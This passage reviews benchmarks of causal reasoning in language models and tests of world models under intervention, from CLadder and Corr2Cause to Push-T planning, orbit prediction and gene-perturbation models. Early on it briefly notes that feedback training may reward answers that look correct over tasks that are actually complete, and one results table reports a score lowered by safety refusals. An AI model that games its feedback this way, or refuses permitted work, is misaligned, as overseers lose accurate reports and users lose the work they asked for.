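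Some developers can restart a task from a saved state and try a different action. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) restarts a business task from saved mornings and judges the alternatives by profit. Restarting solves the problem that Ortega and colleagues found with fixed recordings, because the hidden facts stay the same. In the box game, a learner could try both boxes with the prize in the same place. This requires saving the whole environment, which is usually possible only in a simulation.

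Interaction helps less with errors like the one in CoinRun, where the agent cannot change the variable that matters. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar error in the language model Gopher, which learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression and asked a needless question even when none were missing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on human feedback may similarly reward answers that look correct over tasks that are actually complete. If looking correct and completing the task always coincide in training, more practice under the same feedback will not separate them. Scoring each step of an agent's work can expose errors sooner, but the evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step. It does not show that such scoring would catch an agent that pursued the wrong goal through a long series of steps that were each correct.

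## Tests of causal reasoning in large language models

Researchers can also ask a language model causal questions directly and check its answers. A correct answer can come from memory, from calculation, or from working out how an unfamiliar system behaves. Memory is little help in an environment nobody has written about, so a test meant to predict performance there must use questions the model cannot answer from memory.

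### Recall, calculation and discovery

| Ability | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a causal fact | Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude? | Altitude affects temperature |
| Calculating from a given graph and numbers | Zup affects wib and yom, and wib affects yom. Half of all cases have zup. Without zup, yom occurs in 90% of cases with wib and 80% without it. With zup, the figures are 50% and 40%. Overall, yom occurs in 58% of cases with wib and 72% without. Would yom be more common if every case had wib than if none did? | Yes |
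| Finding structure in new data | Certain objects turn on a detector, and one of them is enough. A red rubber sphere does nothing. A yellow metal sphere and a red metal cylinder together turn it on. Would the cylinder turn it on alone? | Impossible to tell |

The question about wib is the hospital example with invented names. No text links wib to yom, so a model has to adjust for zup. Comparing the overall rates would give the wrong answer. The detector question, adapted from a task in *REASONING GYM* (2025), gives observations but no graph. Either metal object could be responsible, so a model also has to recognise that the evidence is insufficient.

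### The first results

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right for 97% of the pairs in a standard collection, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier algorithm. The earlier algorithms used measurements of the variables rather than their names. The test measures recall, which is useful to an analyst who needs a first draft of a causal graph.

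CLadder, which Jin, Chen and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether models can calculate the answers to causal questions. A program picks a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question, covering association, intervention and counterfactuals. It turns these into a short story with a yes-or-no question and works out the correct answer using formal causal inference. Each question contains all the information needed to answer it, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

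*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports published scores of 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, where guessing would give about 50%. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the formal steps raised its score to 83.4% on questions about association but only 67.5% on those about intervention.

Corr2Cause, by another team that Jin led, tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations among variables with names like A, B and C. With no hidden causes, the claim that A causes C follows if A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, because C must then be a collider. If A and B are instead correlated but independent given C, several Markov equivalent graphs fit, so the correct answer is no.

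*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that 17 language models scored near random on Corr2Cause. Fine-tuned models did well on questions like those in their training data, but their scores collapsed when the variables were renamed or the questions reworded. Vashishtha and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.29 for GPT-4. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true claims the model finds. Only 180 of the 1,162 test claims are true, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.27.

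### Causal parrots

GPT-4 did very well on familiar causes and poorly on unfamiliar ones. This fits the argument of *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), which attributes correct causal answers to learned correlations between causal facts. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view and cites a finding by Chi and colleagues that models do much worse on causal questions more recent than their training data.

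One answer is that recall is a legitimate part of causal inference, since an analyst needs it to choose among the graphs that fit the first hospital's records. Another is that a network can also learn to calculate, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte's small transformer did in a made-up language. Their result doesn't show what large models have learned from ordinary text. To find out, researchers need to test those models on questions whose answers they can't recall.

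### Corr2Cause and CLadder in 2026

Scores on Corr2Cause are now much higher. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions for the PC algorithm and let them reason before answering. GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 0.85, and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.77. Neither is a leading model. Qwen's scores hardly changed when the test used other variable names or reworded claims, unlike those of the early fine-tuned models.

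Sun and colleagues then had the models write down the graph in a fixed format, marking each arrow whose direction the data don't determine, before judging the claim. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 0.89 and Qwen3.5-27B's to 0.86. Writing the same analysis as ordinary prose lowered Qwen's score. To check that Qwen used its graph, they hid the list of correlations and substituted a graph that reversed the correct answer. Qwen switched to the new answer in 90% of cases. Most of its remaining errors came from building the graph rather than reading it.

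On CLadder, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and obtained these scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

Clarke and colleagues do not believe that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on surface features such as question length, the first two probabilities and whether the question contains the word "increase", and it scored 87%. In many questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. In questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". Copies of CLadder have circulated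 online since 2023, so the models may have learned such patterns in training.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the description of the graph and its background lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from almost always right to almost always wrong.

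The random forest is strong evidence that a high CLadder score does not require causal reasoning. The deletions are weaker evidence that the models do no causal reasoning. A question that lists recovery rates by treatment and severity, along with the share of severe cases, strongly suggests the adjustment formula even without the graph. Some questions can also be answered without the numbers. For example, if X and Y are independent causes of a third variable, X has no effect on Y whatever the probabilities are. Learned surface patterns also do not easily explain why reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points.

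Clarke and colleagues' last piece of evidence comes from CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions. All the GPT models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. But it would be strange if GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning were no better at counterfactuals than GPT-3.5. The prompt or the answer key may be faulty, and somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies heavily on the result.

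### Knowing when there is no answer

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new SCM for each case instead of using fixed templates, and a language model writes a story around it. The tested model receives data files and can run code. Some questions ask for an effect that is not identifiable from the graph, and the correct response is to decline to estimate it.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is only an instrument, so the average effect of irrigation on erosion is not identifiable without further assumptions.

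Every model could recover the graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed in recognising what the graph allows. The table shows the share of correct answers on questions with a discrete answer, including those where the model should abstain:

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% (lowered by safety refusals) | 85.4% |
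| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |

The models' most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because the story contained an instrument. Some models answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. The models were also overconfident in their estimates, with 95% intervals that missed the true effect too often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow.

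For a user, these errors matter more than arithmetic slips, because nothing in a confident estimate warns that the effect was unidentifiable.

### Whether training on causal problems carries over

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar write in *CauSim* (2026) that language models still struggle with causal reasoning. They cite four papers from 2023 and 2024 for this claim, and in their own experiments they train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They use GPT-5 only to generate systems for the other models to study. *CauSim* contains no evidence that the claim holds for the best current models, though it may well have been true of the models in the cited papers.

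Its evidence on training is more useful. Astorga and colleagues wrote SCMs as short computer programs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names, so that running a program gives the correct answer to any question about it. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, from small SCMs to larger ones. The model improved on new SCMs of the same kind, on programs with medical variables and on medical SCMs described in ordinary language. For these medical descriptions, training on programs helped more than training on ordinary-language descriptions of the SCMs with meaningless names, and training on both helped most.

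Training that began with easy systems and moved on to harder ones worked better than training only on easy or only on hard systems. Another model improved about as much from systems it generated itself as from those generated by GPT-5. All these tests supplied the full SCM or most of it, so the models learned to carry out causal calculations rather than to discover causes. Astorga and colleagues say that the results do not guarantee that a model has learned fully invariant mechanisms.

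Training a model on general rules can also improve its results on other benchmarks. After Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on transitivity and d-separation, its accuracy on d-separation questions from another benchmark rose from 30% to 70%, and its F1 score on Corr2Cause doubled to about 0.37. This F1 score is above GPT-4's 0.29 but far below the 2026 scores.

Better scores after training can still come from shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on CLadder questions. After training on 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94% on newly generated CLadder questions, compared with 52–64% before training. After training on 4,000 examples, they scored 59–72% on CounterBench. They had been at chance there, so some of what they learned carried over, but the random forest scored higher using only surface features. New questions from the same generator are therefore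 a poor test of whether a model has learned causal inference. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) uses a broader set of nine tests, including distribution shifts, noise and missing data. Clarke and colleagues object that it does not check whether its large gains come from shortcuts.

### Choosing experiments, compared with people

People are not very good at inferring causes from observation alone. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes an experiment by Lagnado and Sloman in which people who watched 50 trials of a three-variable system did no better than chance at picking its causal structure from five options. However, even four-year-olds can draw correct conclusions from simple interventions.

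Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and language models the same machine to investigate. Some of four objects could turn it on. In one version any of these objects was enough, and in the other all of them had to be present. Participants could test any combination as often as they liked, then had to name both the objects and the rule. The table shows how often they got everything right:

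| Participant | Any object is enough | All are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (51 per rule) | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |

The rule that needs all the objects is harder because a success with two objects does not show whether one would have been enough. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models fall short of the top human participants, but they selected those participants for answering perfectly. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. It also used slightly fewer tests in its successful attempts when all the objects were needed, 10.4 against 11.2.

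People did better when they controlled the experiments. When all the objects were needed, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. Others proposed tests but saw the outcomes of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded.

Four objects and two possible rules allow only 32 hypotheses, and models do worse in larger systems. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) let models make a limited number of interventions and then asked them for the whole graph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% for correctly directed arrows and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, while a version of the PC algorithm that chooses its own interventions scored 42.7%. Random graphs scored 23.6%, so Deb and colleagues treat the results mainly as a check on the benchmark. The language models included too many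 arrows and the PC algorithm too few.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) traces some failures to the agents' choice of evidence. A good experiment varies one candidate cause and holds the others fixed, but the agents often failed to set one up. Even with enough observational data to estimate an effect by adjustment, they failed to build the estimator in 80% of the linear cases.

Training can improve how a language model chooses experiments. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose interventions for estimating the mechanisms of a known causal graph. On systems of five variables, its median error was 0.61, against 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method. Each training step involves trying four candidate interventions in the environment and keeping the best, which is practical in a simulator but expensive in a laboratory.

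Few of these tests change the system during the investigation, but Alderete and colleagues switched a detector's rule partway through theirs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an explicit plan for investigating and a separate monitor that alerted it when a reliable rule had stopped working. The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor kept the model from committing to the old rule. Some of the ability to handle a changed mechanism therefore came from software around the model.

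### Answering questions and acting on the answers

A high score on problems that describe a system and a shift in it is evidence that a model can work out the shift's effect, but not that it will rely on causes when nobody mentions them. A model might correctly explain why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients, then use the same misleading pattern when asked to score patients for risk. Checking for this requires testing the same model both on stated causal problems and on tasks that don't mention causes.

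*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In one part of the benchmark, a model answers causal questions and makes specified decisions about a hidden system, using observations and interventions that it requests. In the other, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find which of about 25 controls will restore it. The controls' roles are random, so the model can't rely on background knowledge.

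| Model | Causal questions and decisions, best setup | Systems repaired and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 43% |

The order of the models almost reverses. The difference between answering and acting may not be the only reason, because the two parts also differ in their time limits and types of system. Using code, for example, raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the questions from 64% to 77% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 80% to 61%, partly because writing code used up some of the four turns allowed. Still, a model's score on causal questions was a poor guide to whether it could repair a system.

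In some of the broken systems, confounding makes a helpful change look harmful, as it did with the treatment at the first hospital. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair for 56% of these systems, GPT-6.1 Sol for 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 38%. Across all the systems, the GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction nearly 90% of the time, compared with 44% for Opus, but the GPT-6 models often missed the right dose or a second control. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes of failure.

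The models failed partly because they normally kept only their own notes between turns. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra both repaired and explained 56% of the systems, up from 41%. Repairing a system does not require much causal understanding. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, though it could not explain the causes well.

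## Learned simulators tested by intervention

Developers can also train a network to imitate a system. For example, a network can predict the next state of a robot's workspace from the current state and an action. Researchers call such a network a world model, and a robot can use it to compare actions before performing any of them.

Researchers test what a world model has learned by changing something that never varied in training, such as the colour of a block. They compare the model's prediction, or a plan based on it, with what happens. Richens and colleagues' theorem about goal-reaching agents does not predict the result, because it assumes an agent that already succeeds at many goals, and these models have only learned to predict.

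### Planning after a visual change

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a software platform for such tests. Its main example is Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. Each world model has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers representing the state, and a predictor, which takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. To plan, a search program draws 300 random sequences of actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times.

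LeWM and PLDM learned both the encoder and the predictor from recordings of Push-T. The third model, DINO-WM, learned only the predictor from Push-T and uses an encoder already trained on a large collection of other images. The table shows how often each model's plans succeeded. The last six rows use the same kind of goals as the second row, with one feature changed at a time.

| Test | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
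|---|---|---|---|
| Goals from expert recordings | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Goals from random movements | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| New background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| New disc colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| New block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| New disc size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| New disc shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| New block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The scores in the last six rows are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 attempts each, so differences of a few points mean little. Changing the background colour has a much larger effect, even though it doesn't affect how the block moves. LeWM still did well on backgrounds close to the original white and on green ones, but failed on most red, blue and purple ones. The target in Push-T is green, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular colour contrasts.

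They also checked whether prediction error could indicate that a plan would fail. For LeWM and PLDM, they recorded the error in 256 attempts in each of four settings, ranging from training recordings to random movements with every feature changed. Errors grew with the distribution shift, but the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

One possible reason is that a planner only needs the model to rank actions correctly. Suppose one action would leave the block 1 cm from the goal and another would leave it 3 cm away. If the model predicts 4 cm and 6 cm, it is wrong by 3 cm each time, but the planner still picks the better action. If it predicts 2.5 cm and 2 cm, its errors are smaller, but the planner picks the worse action.

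### Why new shapes are harder than new colours

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) compared LeWM and DINO-WM with their own model, SlotContrast-WM. Like DINO-WM, it uses features from a pre-trained vision network that stays frozen during training. It groups these features into "slots", ideally one for each object.

When objects in Push-T changed colour, SlotContrast-WM had the highest success rates, DINO-WM did moderately worse than usual, and LeWM's success rate collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three, especially LeWM. In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the two models with pre-trained features stayed close to their normal success rates after every change. When the background colour or camera angle changed, LeWM's success rate fell almost to 48%, the rate that random actions achieve. DINO-WM has no slots, so Nazirjonov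 and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the pre-trained features. The table is consistent with this, since new colours for the disc or block lowered DINO-WM's success rate by only two points, although it started at just 20%.

Every model failed in Push-T when objects changed shape. We can see why by writing the system as two mechanisms:

- image ← g(state, colours, lighting)
- next state ← f(state, action, shapes)

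A new colour changes the image but not how objects move. The predictor is therefore still correct, and the model only needs an encoder that recognises the state despite the new colour. A vision network trained on many other images can provide one. A new shape also changes the motion, because an L-shaped block turns differently from a T-shaped one when pushed at the same point. Shape never varied in the recordings, so they contain no evidence about how it affects motion, and better visual features cannot replace that evidence.

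Nazirjonov and colleagues also blame the changed contact between objects, but their test does not isolate it, because a new shape also looks different. Changing the block's mass or friction without changing its appearance would be a cleaner test. Maes and colleagues found that PLDM did as well with a new disc shape as with the original, so the new disc can still push the block in a way that PLDM predicts well enough. LeWM's success rate halved after the same change, probably in large part because the disc looked unfamiliar.

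### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The two descriptions come apart under intervention. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, but anyone who simply extended the old orbit would expect it to keep circling.

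Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To find out whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, they used a method called an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose the state that the supposed law depends on, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
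2. Generate 100 small datasets in which the output is a simple function of that state, with a different function for each dataset.
3. Train a separate copy of the model further on each dataset.
4. Check whether the copies treat new inputs with similar states alike and inputs with different states differently.

Many functions fit a small dataset, so a copy's outputs on new inputs are evidence of what it relies on. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with similar states.

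Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state gave Newton's law every time.

This probe changes the task but not the solar system. Its result is strong evidence that the network cannot reuse Newton's law for related problems, but it does not directly test how well the network predicts orbits after a change such as the sun losing mass.

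In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Its representations of the bins matched their true positions only roughly (R² of 0.86), and without accurate positions it could not calculate a force that depends on distance.

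Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. When a transformer could use only two, a linear decoder recovered the force from its activations almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). When one could use 100, the decoder recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998).

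The physics explains much of this difference. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

A network that receives only two past positions of a planet has to calculate something close to the acceleration to predict accurately, as in Newton's method, while a network that receives 100 can fit an ellipse, as in Kepler's. The networks with more past positions also made better predictions, so a developer who selected for accuracy would choose Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to generalise better to unfamiliar situations but did not test this. The sun had the same mass in all their training orbits, so the networks could not learn from the data how motion depends on that mass.

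### Editing the board in Othello

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, and found that they could decode the positions of the pieces from its activations. They then intervened by editing the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on that board. As with the arrow that Butkus and Kriegeskorte added inside their network, this is evidence that the network uses the decoded information.

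Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1, so different sequences of moves that led to the same board shared a label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the transformer use the board more in a new task.

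Another type of network, trained further to output the whole board, often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. This suggests that the two results are compatible, because a network can represent the board well enough to choose legal moves, which is what the edits tested, without having a complete board that it can use for other tasks.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on sequences of random legal moves. The network had been trained on real games, in which players try to win. It was more likely to predict a legal move when its attention pattern clearly encoded a causal graph of the earlier moves. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the edits.

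### Genes never perturbed in training

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of one gene and measure how thousands of others respond. They cannot test every gene and combination in every type of cell, so they want models that predict the results. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) presented a neural network that uses known relationships between genes to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. The paper reported that the network predicted better than an earlier deep learning model and two simple baselines.

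In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared GEARS and six other deep learning models with simpler methods. Five of the seven were foundation models, pre-trained on large collections of cell measurements.

The first test used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining 62 pairs. The baseline added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. For example, if raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and raising gene B quadruples it, the baseline predicts that raising both will multiply it by eight. The baseline used no data on pairs, yet every deep learning model had a substantially larger error.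 For most of the measured genes, three foundation models predicted the same activity regardless of which genes were raised.

In the second test, the models had to predict the effects of genes never perturbed in training, using three datasets. One baseline always predicted the average result of the training perturbations. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y contains the measured activities, each row of G describes a measured gene by ten numbers, each row of P describes a perturbed gene in the same way, W is a matrix fitted to the training data, and b is the average activity of each measured gene. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline.

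The best method was the linear model with P estimated from a separate perturbation experiment, which used a different cell line for two of the three datasets. Pre-training on ordinary cell measurements gave only a small benefit over random numbers. This fits the causal hierarchy, since the ordinary measurements are mostly observational and the perturbations are interventions. But experimenters had already perturbed the test genes in the separate experiment, so the method transferred known effects between experiments rather than predicting the effects of perturbing genes that nobody had perturbed before.

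Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Systema* (2025) found on ten datasets that simple averages did about as well as GEARS and two other deep learning models. An average can do well if many perturbations affect cells in a similar way, for example by slowing their growth. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple baseline that beat the best deep learning models.

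The question was still open in 2026. A review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models for single-cell data often do no better than simpler methods. It calls for clarity about what such models should be able to do, how to measure it and which baselines to use. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports the result in its title for four datasets, but on a different task, in which the models predict how a new group of cells will respond to a familiar stimulus.

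### Adding causal structure to world models

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026), Ding, Lai and colleagues added a layer that arranges a world model's internal variables in an acyclic causal graph. They tested it with eight world models in each of four simulated domains. In each test, they changed part of the state, such as an object's position, and reran the simulator. The model then had to pick the resulting image from a set of candidates. The table gives the average share of correct first choices.

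| Domain | Without the causal layer | With the causal layer | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-body gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| 2D shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

The score nearly doubled for gravity but rose by only one to three points elsewhere. Even the gain for gravity may owe little to causal structure. In another experiment on one gravity model, the full method raised the score from 11.5% to 31.0%, but the same method without the causal layer reached 27.7%, so most of the improvement came from other changes to training. Ding and colleagues also used the simulator's true state to train the causal layer, and ran each comparison with a single random seed. In one chemistry model, adding the layer reduced accuracy on ordinary next-step prediction from 99.5% to 16.0%.

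Nazirjonov and colleagues tested another causal addition, taken from an earlier model, C-JEPA. It hides the histories of some objects during training so that the model has to predict them from the others, which is meant to teach the model how objects interact. With well-separated slots and no separate input for the disc's position, hiding one slot lowered planning success in Push-T from 84.7% to 72.0%, and hiding two lowered it to 34.0%.

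Hiding one slot helped only when the slots were poor and the model also received the disc's position directly. In that case, it raised success from 73.3% to 85.3%. With the same poor slots but no position input, it lowered success from 74.7% to 52.0%. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore suspect that the model was using the position input as a shortcut instead of learning how the objects interact. They made these comparisons under the training conditions, so hiding slots might still help after the conditions shift.
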